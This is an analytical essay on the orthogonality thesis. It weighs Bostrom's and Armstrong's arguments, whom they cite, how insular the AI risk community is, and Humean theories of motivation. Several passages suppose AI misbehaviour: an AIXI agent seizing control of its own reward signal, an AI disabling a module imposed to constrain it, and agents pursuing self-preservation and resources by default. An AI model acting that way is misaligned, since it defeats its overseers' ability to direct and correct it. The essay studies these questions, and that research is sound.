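# The orthogonality thesis: what supports it, and how much comes from outside the AI risk community

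## What the thesis claims and what would count as outside support

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that how intelligent a mind is, artificial or otherwise, does not determine its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the thesis and gave it its usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes (hence "orthogonal"), with every point on the graph representing a possible agent. He held that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have "more or less any final goal".

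Much of the case for worrying about advanced AI depends on this claim. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) set out the argument in order to criticize it: (1) superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control; (2) any level of intelligence can go with any goals; therefore, superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity's existence. Without the second premise, one could hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself that people matter. Critics ask whether the premise has any support beyond the assertions of people who already accept the conclusion.

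An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Making paperclips is an instrumental goal for a factory worker who does it for the wage. Bostrom's examples of odd final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi for ever, and making as many paperclips as possible. An agent with the last of these goals, the paperclip maximiser, is now the standard example in the debate.

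Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, and other writers on AI define the word similarly. The mathematician Häggström (2021) cites two such definitions in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Stuart Russell defines an entity as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. Neither definition requires the goals to be sensible.

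The hedge "more or less" covers some real exceptions. Complicated goals take up memory, so a very simple system may have no room for one. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did much to spread the idea, adds goals that nobody could pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd (*Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum). *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which treats "more or less" as a guide to what is typically possible, gives counterexamples that depend on the agent's environment. Häggström describes a setting of roughly this kind, in which a stronger machine captures a paperclip maximiser and offers it a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it will adopt ecosystem preservation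 as its goal instead. By its own standard, the maximiser should accept. None of these exceptions supports the hope that intelligence brings decency with it.

### Three claims under one name

People use "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims that differ greatly in strength. The weakest, the possibility claim, is that an agent with any given pairing of intelligence and goal could exist. Bostrom's 2012 thesis is close to this. He cautions in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply anything about how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Yudkowsky likewise reads the thesis as "there exists at least one possible agent" across the whole range of possible designs, so one design's inability to hold some goal does not refute it.

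The stronger buildability claim is that known or foreseeable methods can produce capable systems with a very wide range of goals. Two frequently discussed methods are reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system to raise the score. Fine-tuning is further training of an already capable model on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A separate and often hard question is whether a trained system ends up pursuing the score itself or something that merely accompanied a high score during training.

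The independence claim is that, among the AI systems people actually train, knowing how capable a system is gives you little or no information about its goals. In symbols, P(goal | capability) ≈ P(goal).

Suppose a company built a working paperclip maximiser that could run factories, bargain with suppliers and outwit competitors, all to make paperclips. This would prove the possibility claim for that goal at that level of skill, as would a sound theoretical proof that such a machine could exist. To support the buildability claim, the company would also need to apply the same method to other goals, such as maximising staples or birdsong, and get an equally able machine each time. If the method produced highly capable machines for only some goals, the range of buildable combinations of goals and ability would be narrower than the possible range.

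The machine on display is nearly worthless as evidence for the independence claim. Its makers may have thrown away a thousand prototypes that did not pursue paperclips, or nobody else may ever have tried to build such a machine. A survey that applied one measure of goals to many systems, weak and strong, that people had trained for their own reasons would help. It could show whether paperclip-like aims become rarer or more common as capability rises.

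Even a clear trend between capability and goals would need careful interpretation, because it could reflect what developers choose to build. The Effective Altruism Forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* points out that nearly all developers want AI whose motives people can live with, and that if such motives are not vastly harder to build than others, most general AI may end up with them. If the developers of the most capable models also put the most work into this, capability and good aims would rise together. That would count against independence among real systems, but it would tell us nothing about how intelligence itself affects goals. The thesis could also be true and harmless. If every laboratory trained the same benevolent aim into every model, capability would carry no information about goals, but the models would not be dangerous. The case for alarm also depends on a second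 premise, stated in the post, that the space of possible goals is enormous and only a tiny part of it is compatible with human survival.

The post raises the concern that readers slide from the weakest claim to the strongest, and reports two informal polls meant to measure this. In one, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and, by the post's own account, the wording was open to misreading, but the results suggest that the thesis's name alone doesn't tell readers which claim is meant.

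In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, much as a person with an IQ of 180 could care mostly about heroin. But he rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the thesis and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. He argues that intelligence and goals normally diverge that far only when someone has worked to separate them. As evidence, he says that education has improved people's aims as well as their abilities, and that the scholars who backed the Nazis were mostly second-rate. This is weak evidence about machines, because humans share an ancestry and, to some extent, an upbringing. But it bears on the practically relevant claim, and thought experiments about paperclip maximisers don't rebut it.

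Even if intelligence and goals are not independent, the result may not be good for humans. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but denies that training, competition and self-modification would tend to preserve one. It argues that these pressures would instead favour more intelligence for its own sake, with no promise of kindness to humans. The essay also lists evidence that would change its author's mind, which almost nobody else in the dispute does. One example is increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets while their picture of the world changes radically.

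Yudkowsky divides the thesis differently, into "weak" and "strong" forms. The weak form is the possibility claim: for any goal that an agent could work out how to achieve, some possible agent pursues it. To explain the strong form, he imagines aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. A person who wanted the money would have no special trouble planning how to make paperclips, and would remember to eat and do research along the way. On the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can plan at least as well, and needs no distorted reasoning or blind spot to keep pursuing them.

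That claim is stronger than saying such agents are possible, but weaker than saying people could build them. If odd goals severely limited an agent's capability, no method could produce a highly capable paperclip maximiser. The strong form removes that obstacle but does not supply a method. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says explicitly that any given way of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil and others harder. Neither form of the thesis implies that capability and goals are unrelated among the systems people train.

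### Is it true by definition?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose has called the thesis trivial, false or meaningless. The charge of triviality is easy to understand, because if intelligence just means skill at achieving whatever goals one has, then intelligence and goals can vary separately by definition. Häggström comes close to saying this when he argues that instrumental intelligence is exactly what a paperclip-making AI needs, because the term means the ability to achieve goals.

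The word "goal" can also be defined in a way that protects the thesis from counterexamples. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier aim, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine which did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "paperclips until something worthier turns up". With both definitions in place, no change in any machine's apparent goal could count against the thesis, which is a serious drawback. Häggström's better answer is that a paperclip maximiser weighing up a new goal would judge the switch by the number of paperclips it led to, and so would nearly always refuse.

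One can also reject the definition of intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes the purely instrumental definition as a value-laden choice, and proposes that the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing could also count as a form of intelligence. A paperclip maximiser would have little of that ability. Yudkowsky replies that a machine able to build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's entire energy output) is just as powerful whatever we call it. This seems right as an answer about danger, and Bostrom chose the narrow sense of the word for much the same reason. Yudkowsky's reply does not address the paper's other point, about what kind of AI people should try to build.

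The narrow definition also lets Bostrom stay neutral on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks about them. Even if such truths exist and fully understanding them would motivate anyone to act, an agent might be very good at planning but unable to understand them.

Defining intelligence without reference to goals does not make the thesis trivial, because two traits can be distinct by definition and still be correlated, as height and weight are. Supporters still have to show that an agent with a strange goal can become very good at planning, that the goal survives as the agent learns and reflects, and that there is some practical way to make such an agent. How often this would happen is a separate question.

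The first of these is disputed. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a single-minded maximiser would have too many options to assess. For example, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, possible 500-word answers, more than any computer could ever assess. Language models avoid this problem because they generate plausible continuations directly, and they learned what is plausible from human writing, which mixes knowledge with values. Heylighen thinks that removing the values would also remove the competence. The argument establishes that a capable planner needs some learned sense of what is relevant. It shows much less convincingly that this sense has to be ethical, since a good forger also knows precisely which details matter. But if Heylighen were right, Yudkowsky's strong form would be false under the same definition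 of intelligence, so the strong form cannot be true by definition.

Yudkowsky presents the thesis as "empirically-true-in-practice" and accepts that it could be false. He says it would be contradicted if an agent with any goal other than being nice turned out to have special difficulty in making sure it keeps pursuing that goal, or in designing successors that share it. The LessWrong post *Contra Nora Belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* adds that Yudkowsky himself once argued for building a superintelligence on the grounds that it would help us achieve the meaning of life, whatever that turned out to be. The thesis has content, since it led its best-known advocate to abandon that position. Commenters on the post fairly object that the thesis still gives no probabilities.

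### Who is inside, and does it matter?

The AI risk community is the researchers, institutes, funders and forums working to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Outside support for the thesis means an argument or finding from people who were not part of that community, or who worked before it existed, and who had some purpose other than arguing that AI is dangerous.

The AI risk community is visible in co-authorship data, though its boundary is blurred. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety research back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement in which many treat preventing human extinction as a moral priority. They mapped who writes with whom across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher,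 73.5% were with another safety specialist. Yet among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51% fell into a mixed category. The sorting relied on keywords, and "safety" here includes people who work on robustness or security and may never think about extinction. So although the figures are good evidence of clustering, they are a poor guide to whether a particular person belongs to the community.

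To judge whether a piece of work counts as outside support, it helps to ask who produced it, for what purpose, and whether it would still hold up if nobody had ever worried about AI.

David Hume, who wrote about human motives in the eighteenth century, is outside on all three questions, although it was Bostrom who extended his theory to machines. An engineer who rewrites a robot's reward function to make it walk backwards is probably outside as well. A safety team that fine-tunes a language model to see whether it can be made to behave badly is inside on the first two questions. It may be largely outside on the third, because the team's fears don't change how the model behaves, and people unconnected to the team can repeat the experiment. Aaronson is harder to classify, because he was working on safety at OpenAI when he explained why he was not terrified of AI. Criticism needs sorting in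 the same way, since some of the sharpest attacks on loose uses of the thesis appeared on the community's own forums.

A finding from inside the AI risk community can still be true, and a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. But evidence short of proof is more open to bias, because people who expect a certain answer choose which experiments to run and which results to write up, and their first readers are often colleagues who expect the same answer. Outside support is useful because outsiders are less likely to make the same mistakes. Outsiders have interests too, and a company selling a model has an incentive to find the model's goals reassuring. The first two questions therefore matter most for work that nobody else can check, and much less once someone with no stake in the answer has got the same result.

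## What the founding papers argue and whom they cite

Two papers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set out the basic case for the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argued for it in about four pages, and his colleague Stuart Armstrong defended it at greater length in 2013. Neither paper reports an experiment, so the case depends on how good the arguments are and where their premises come from.

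### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom starts by imagining a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but they are close together in this space because their brains had the same basic structure and types of neuron. An intelligent alien could be much stranger, though evolution would probably have left it with some concerns we would recognise, such as food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of them.

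This is a good argument against assuming that clever machines will want what clever people want, but it does not show that a capable mind exists at every point in the space. Bostrom supports that claim partly by saying that one can "easily conceive" of an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. Being able to conceive of something doesn't show that it is possible, since people can conceive of a largest prime number until they see the proof that there isn't one. Bostrom adds that such an AI would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is a version of the buildability claim, and he gives no argument or citation for it. It was a natural assumption when people expected programmers to write goals in by hand. It is less obviously true of language models, which absorb a lot about values from human writing.

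Bostrom's most important step is the claim that intelligent search for good plans "can be performed in the service of any goal". Bostrom gives no argument for this, and it is easy to see why he thought it needed none. A route planner works equally well for a hospital and a casino, and its search doesn't depend on whether the trip is worth making. Bostrom infers that, with a few exceptions, every pairing of intelligence and goal describes a logically possible agent. But a route planner gets its destination from a user, while an agent has to hold its goal for itself, keep it while it learns, and work out which of countless facts bear on it. Bostrom touches on this when he says that a goal may need to be "functionally integrated" with the agent's decision-making, but he treats it only as a demand on processing power and perhaps on intelligence.

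Bostrom then considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would inevitably acquire certain beliefs, such as beliefs about what is good, and that these would inevitably motivate it. Hume held that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. If he was right, the second part of the objection is wrong. This gives the thesis only limited support, because it removes one reason for doubt but doesn't support the claim about planning.

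Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on Hume, and describes three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate on their own:

- **Overriding desires.** A machine might feel some pull towards kindness and still want paperclips more. This assumes that any degree of intelligence can coexist with an overwhelming desire for anything at all, which is close to the thesis itself.
- **Missing beliefs.** A machine might be arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate, for instance because it cannot fully understand moral facts. This is the most substantial of the fallbacks, because people can argue about it without first settling the thesis.
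- **An alien design.** A machine might contain nothing that clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire, so that a theory about how the two interact in humans would not apply. Bostrom says this would rescue the thesis if people could build such a system to pursue any given goal. That condition assumes what the thesis is supposed to establish.

Bostrom says that all of this could or might be true. In the abstract, he accurately describes the paper as "briefly arguing" for its claims. Its main achievement is to separate intelligence from richer ideas of rationality. For example, Derek Parfit's imaginary man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he can still plan.

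Bostrom also thinks that a superintelligence's goals could be predicted to some extent. We could infer them from what its designers wanted, if they were competent, or from the person whose brain they copied, if they built it that way. Almost any agent would also have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, since these help with nearly every goal. Bostrom calls this last idea the instrumental convergence thesis, and most of the paper is about it.

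### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong begins *General Purpose Intelligence* by admitting that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". To deal with exceptions like those Bostrom allowed for, Armstrong excludes goals that are unmanageably complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. Armstrong also sets aside the dispute over moral realism, because it is contentious and because the paper's question of which motivations people could actually code into an AI is mainly empirical.

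Armstrong's starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. At each moment AIXI receives an observation and a number, the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far, and it gives shorter programs more weight. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. It then scores each available action *a* roughly as follows:

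score(*a*) = Σ<sub>*q*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> × *R*(*q*, *a*)

Here *q* ranges over the programs that fit the evidence, and *R*(*q*, *a*) is the reward AIXI could expect after doing *a* if *q* correctly described the world. AIXI takes the action with the highest score, observes what happens, and repeats.

AIXI follows this procedure whatever its reward tracks, so it plans for paperclips as skilfully as for rescued kittens. Armstrong points out that any measurable goal can supply a reward signal, and that AIXI is in theory the best possible reward maximiser, up to a finite constant. So, mathematically, a supremely capable agent exists for every measurable goal.

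As an existence proof, this is much stronger than Bostrom's single sentence, but it has two gaps. First, AIXI pursues the reward signal, so if it could seize control of the signal, it would have no further reason to make paperclips. Armstrong mentions "subtle issues" about measuring goals in a footnote but doesn't discuss them further. Second, AIXI could never run, because no computer, however large, can complete the calculation. Computable approximations exist in theory, but they need enormous resources.

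This second gap matters because some objections to the thesis are about limited resources. Heylighen objects that a single-minded maximiser would be overwhelmed by the number of options. This applies to machines with finite computing power, which are the ones people worry about, but not to AIXI, which can examine every option.

Armstrong tries to extend the argument from idealised agents to real ones by imagining an AIXI-like super-agent that wants paperclips and has to design a machine that could run in our universe and make them. The super-agent would design the best machine possible, which Armstrong takes to be the capable real-world maximiser that the thesis requires. But the best possible machine might not be very good. Armstrong's conclusion holds only if the super-agent could design a capable one, which is the point in dispute.

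Armstrong also lists what a sceptic must accept about any goal they say no capable machine could have. Even a society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive could not design an efficient machine to pursue it, and no training or evolution could produce one. A rich society devoted to the goal could not achieve it either, which is very hard to believe if the goal is making paperclips. As Armstrong says, these claims all follow from the sceptic's original one, so they show how strong that claim is but are not separate evidence against it.

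Armstrong next assumes that humans could build human-level AI and asks which goals they could give it. Some designs have a separate utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome, and people could change the AI's goal by replacing that function. This argument covers only such designs, and Armstrong accepts that neural networks are not among them. The range of human motivation is better evidence. Saints, serial killers, self-cannibals and conceptual artists all have roughly the same kind of brain, so an AI modelled on human minds could presumably have any goal that some human has had.

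Armstrong proposes some odd designs for AIs with goals outside the human range. In one, a simple module threatens to erase the rest of the AI unless it makes enough progress towards a goal, like someone forcing an engineer to work at gunpoint. Other designs add random errors to an agent and then restore its lost intelligence, or create an agent whose only aim is to thwart someone else. The gunpoint example shows that an able mind can serve a purpose it does not share. It is less convincing as a way of giving the whole system that purpose, because a clever enough AI would try to disable the module. Armstrong expects a human-like mind under such a threat to adopt the imposed goal before long, and cites an article on Stockholm syndrome from the *FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin*.

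Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for superintelligences, because the process that creates one might be unable to give it certain goals. One possibility is convergence, in which every superintelligence that people build ends up with one of a few goals. Armstrong replies that the builders would have goals of their own and would try to stop the machine drifting away from those goals, so convergence would have to happen even when builders expected it and tried to prevent it. Another possibility is incompleteness, in which no superintelligence could be built with goals from certain whole categories. Armstrong concedes that the reply works less well here, and that incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis.

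The best argument at this stage involves an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. If a human-level AI that wants paperclips could ask an oracle which action would produce the most, the two together would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. To deny this, one has to believe that accurate predictions become unavailable when whoever asks for them has the wrong goal, which would be strange. But the argument depends on the oracle having no aims that would affect its answers, and anyone who thinks great intelligence brings moral concern will doubt that such an oracle could exist.

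Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines people could build, not to have proved it, and that seems about right. The paper makes a strong case for the possibility claim and a suggestive one for the buildability claim. It makes no case for the independence claim, since Armstrong expects real designers to aim for a narrow range of the possible goals.

### Whom the papers cite

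Bostrom lists 22 works and cites 10 of them in the section on orthogonality. Armstrong lists 15. Many of these works serve purposes other than supporting the thesis, such as defining a term or representing an opponent's view. In the table, a work counts as support if the author uses it as a reason for the thesis, as an illustration of such a reason, or as part of one of the constructions.

| | Bostrom | Armstrong | Total |
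|---|---|---|---|
| Works cited in support | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| *Origin:* earlier philosophy | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| *Origin:* computer science | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Origin:* the authors' own circle | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| *Origin:* other | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Kind:* argument or example | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| *Kind:* theorem | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| *Kind:* experiment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Kind:* other | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bostrom's philosophical sources are three defences of Hume's theory, by Michael Smith, David Lewis and Neil Sinhababu, and two books by Parfit. His one computer science source is Joseph Weizenbaum's book about the early chatbot ELIZA, and he also cites an essay by Yudkowsky, from his and Armstrong's circle. Armstrong cites Hume and Laplace, Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber for the formal agents, and the FBI article. He also cites four works from the circle: Bostrom's paper, a report on copying human brains into software, a paper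 on oracles, and Steve Omohundro's work on the drives that advanced AI would tend to have.

Several of these are borderline. Parfit thought the man with the Tuesday problem was irrational, and Bostrom uses the example only to show that irrational people can be intelligent. Bostrom cites Weizenbaum and Yudkowsky to illustrate our habit of seeing human traits in things that lack them, which doesn't directly support the thesis. Without these four works, Bostrom has three supporting citations, all in one footnote about Hume. Hutter's and Schmidhuber's papers both appeared in a volume called *Artificial General Intelligence*, so they might not count as mainstream under a strict definition. Omohundro could count as an ordinary computer scientist, though Bostrom's paper builds directly on Omohundro's work. Bostrom also names Hume in the text but lists none of Hume's books, so Hume counts only as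 one of Armstrong's citations.

By these counts, the founders also cited people outside their own circle. Bostrom's citations from within that circle are mostly about instrumental convergence. Of the 12 works he cites only outside the orthogonality section, eight are by him, Omohundro or researchers at Yudkowsky's institute. Armstrong also cites four works by or about people who think that rational agents, or AIs, tend towards morality.

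A fairer complaint is that Bostrom's outside sources help answer an objection, but he cites nothing for the claim that planning can serve any goal. AIXI is the best support for that claim in either paper. Hutter designed it as a general theory of intelligence, so it can reasonably count as outside support for the possibility claim, even though Armstrong, not Hutter, used it that way.

The acknowledgements point to the AI risk community more than the references do. Bostrom and Armstrong thank each other, and both thank Owain Evans, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg. Bostrom also thanks three anonymous referees. The institute where both men worked funded Armstrong, who posted the final version of his paper on LessWrong after a journal had accepted it.

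### How closed is the community?

Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. This matches their separate figures for the two fields (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) exactly if everyone whose papers mix the two is left out. There would then be 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics for each link between the fields, and 4.91 out of 5.91 is 83.1%. But about half the authors in the network have mixed records, so the 83.1% seems to apply only to collaborations among specialists, not to all collaborations.

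The study also began with 102,329 conference papers and kept only those about safety or ethics, so it cannot show whether safety researchers are cut off from machine learning as a whole. As Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, co-authorship does not capture influence through citation. Researchers who have never worked together may still read each other's work closely. Co-authorship also does not establish agreement about the orthogonality thesis, since even regular co-authors may disagree about it.

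The topics of AI safety and AI ethics papers suggest that the two fields are less separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysed the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, about half from each field. They found that safety papers have grown more similar to the average ethics paper over time. Some of this may reflect a shared interest in problems such as transparency and misleading benchmarks. They warn that some of the recent change may come from AI writing tools, which make prose more alike.

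In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) collected 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and grouped them by how much their reference lists overlap. Removing irrelevant material left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. The AI cluster shared an especially large number of references with the cluster of founding texts, where Bostrom's early work on existential risk is prominent. A small group of authors wrote most of the founding-texts cluster, but this was not true of the AI cluster.

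So writers on AI risk do draw on common sources, but they don't necessarily agree with them. Müller and Cannon's critique of the argument from orthogonality is in the same AI cluster as the papers that warn about AI risk, because critics have to cite the people they criticise. The search also required each document to mention catastrophic or existential risk, so it would usually miss a philosopher of motivation or a robotics engineer whose work bears on the thesis.

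*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is a qualitative study of how the AI safety community forms and sustains its beliefs through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups, with roots in effective altruism and the study of existential risk, have merged into a single community whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. According to a summary from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, members have also dispersed through industry, academia and policy organisations. An idea could plausibly spread through such a community without much outside scrutiny, but the study does not show that the orthogonality thesis spread that way. Members' dispersal also gives outsiders more chances to challenge the thesis.

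Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of the field's organisations depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, and that researchers often publish on LessWrong before, or instead of, submitting to a journal. Non-academic researchers said they avoided conferences partly because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, belongs to the same circle of donors.

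In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded them alone. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations seriously. This result is a reason to be cautious about experiments from inside the community. It matters much less for Bostrom's and Armstrong's philosophical arguments, which anyone can check by reading them.

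None of these studies traces the orthogonality thesis itself. To do that, someone would have to gather the papers that cite Bostrom or Armstrong for it, identify who wrote them, and record whether each one argues for the thesis, tests it or assumes it.

### Do later papers test the thesis?

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), by the psychologists Myers and Everett, comes closest to looking like a test of the thesis. They ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. In some, people rated an AI, read about a breakthrough that made it much more intelligent, and rated it again. People tended to judge the smarter AI more moral. They expected it to understand moral norms better and, to a lesser degree, to care more about acting well.

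These experiments measured what the British public believes about machines and did not test any machine's goals. Myers and Everett write that even if the public rejected the orthogonality thesis outright, it "could still be true (or false)". They use the thesis to explain why it might be risky to trust a machine because it is intelligent.

Their paper also shows how easily the stronger and weaker versions of the thesis are confused. They say, correctly, that the thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and morality in practice. Elsewhere they quote Armstrong's claim about which agents can exist and conclude that we should be able to infer nothing about an AI's goals from its intelligence. This conclusion is the independence claim, which Armstrong's argument does not support.

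Other papers use the thesis as a premise. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses it to argue that wisdom differs from intelligence, because orthogonality would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. A reader who thinks intelligence does bring wisdom would reject orthogonality instead. The paper also credits Bostrom with having "formalized" the point, though his paper contains no formal model or proof of it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more careful, taking from Bostrom only that high capability "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals. It then asks whether most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power. Its conclusions depend on the thesis and add no evidence for it.

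Heylighen argues against the thesis on the grounds that organisms learn what they need to know to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built into it from the start. This argument also lacks experimental support, and it concerns evolved minds. Bostrom began by pointing out that artificial minds need not share that history. The objection therefore applies most strongly to language models and least to something like AIXI.

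## Hume's theory of motivation and its modern defences

Bostrom's most relevant outside citations concern whether knowledge alone can ever make an agent act. According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, it cannot, because action always requires a separate desire. If so, a machine could know everything about human suffering and do nothing about it because it had no relevant desire. The modern defenders Bostrom cites, Michael Smith, David Lewis and Neil Sinhababu, argue for different claims, some of which support the orthogonality thesis more than others.

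### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume attacked the old picture of virtue as the victory of reason over passion (his word for both desires and emotions). He wanted to prove that reason alone can never move the will, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing it.

Hume began by dividing reasoning into two kinds. One deals with abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and nobody acts on arithmetic alone. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. The other kind deals with causes and effects. Someone who expects an object to cause pain feels an aversion to it, and reasoning then extends that aversion to the object's causes. The impulse to act comes from the expected pain, and reasoning only directs it. If we cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning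 that one produced the other would not move us to act.

Hume argued that if reason alone cannot motivate action, it cannot oppose a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can hold a passion back. Whatever restrains a passion must therefore be another passion. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argued that a passion, unlike a belief, represents nothing and so cannot be false. Being angry, on his account, no more refers to anything than being thirsty or being more than five feet tall. A passion can therefore conflict with reason only indirectly, when it rests on a false belief about what exists or about which means will work. For example, a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't. On Hume's view, a passion that involves no such mistake cannot be criticised as unreasonable.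 In his best-known example, he wrote that a person could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason, and could equally choose ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort.

People often feel that reason is restraining them. Hume argued that they are mistaking calm passions for reason, because these passions disturb the mind so little. His examples included benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, which he called instincts "originally implanted in our natures". On this view, decency comes from such instincts rather than from good reasoning, so a being that lacked them could reason just as well without caring about others.

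The argument has two weak points. First, Hume's claim that passions represent nothing is hard to believe, since people are normally angry at someone about something. Second, he assumed that there are only two kinds of reasoning. His opponents think there is also reasoning about what is worth doing, and if there is, he has not shown that it cannot motivate us.

### Smith's argument from direction of fit

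Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, avoided the first of these problems by allowing desires to have content. On Smith's account, desires differ from beliefs in their "direction of fit" with the world. The idea goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the shopper should change what is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the detective should change the record. Desires are like the shopping list, and beliefs are like the detective's record.

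The argument then runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason to do something has, among other things, a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world is supposed to fit.
3. Desires are states of this kind. Beliefs are not, because they are supposed to fit the world.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

A motivating reason is whatever explains an action psychologically, whether or not it justifies the action. In *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, lecture notes on Smith's paper, Holton (2009) gives the example of standing on someone's foot. The pain you are causing gives you a reason to get off, but if you stay there because you want to hurt the person, that desire is your motivating reason. Smith's conclusion concerns only motivating reasons.

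To make the second and third premises less metaphorical, Smith described how beliefs and desires behave. A belief that it is raining tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, while a desire for rain tends to persist and, where possible, to prompt the person to act. Some beliefs and desires don't fit this description. A stick half under water looks bent, but few people stop believing that it is straight. The philosophers David Sobel and David Copp described a basketball fan who wants the team to win but drops the desire as soon as the team falls behind, so by Smith's test the desire looks like a belief. Such cases show that the test is too simple, but they give little reason to think that beliefs and desires are the same thing.

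A more serious difficulty is that "desire" may become too broad. Hopes and wishes also have the shopper's direction of fit, and Smith dealt with them by using the wider term "pro-attitude". As Holton points out, if anything that gets a person to act counts as a pro-attitude, the theory becomes true by definition. If desires must meet some further condition, it is not obvious that every action involves one. An intention, for example, can move a person to act but seems different from a desire. Holton also mentions a man who compulsively switches on every radio he finds and gets no pleasure from it. We might hesitate to say that he wants the radios on.

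This difficulty is worse with machines. We can call whatever steers a machine its "desire", but if the word means only that, we learn nothing about which desires an intelligent machine will have from the fact that it must have some.

### States that are both belief and desire

The third premise also rules out "besires", hypothetical states that are both beliefs and desires. Moral judgements might be besires. For example, the judgement that racism is wrong seems both to be true or false, like a belief, and to motivate whoever makes it to oppose racism.

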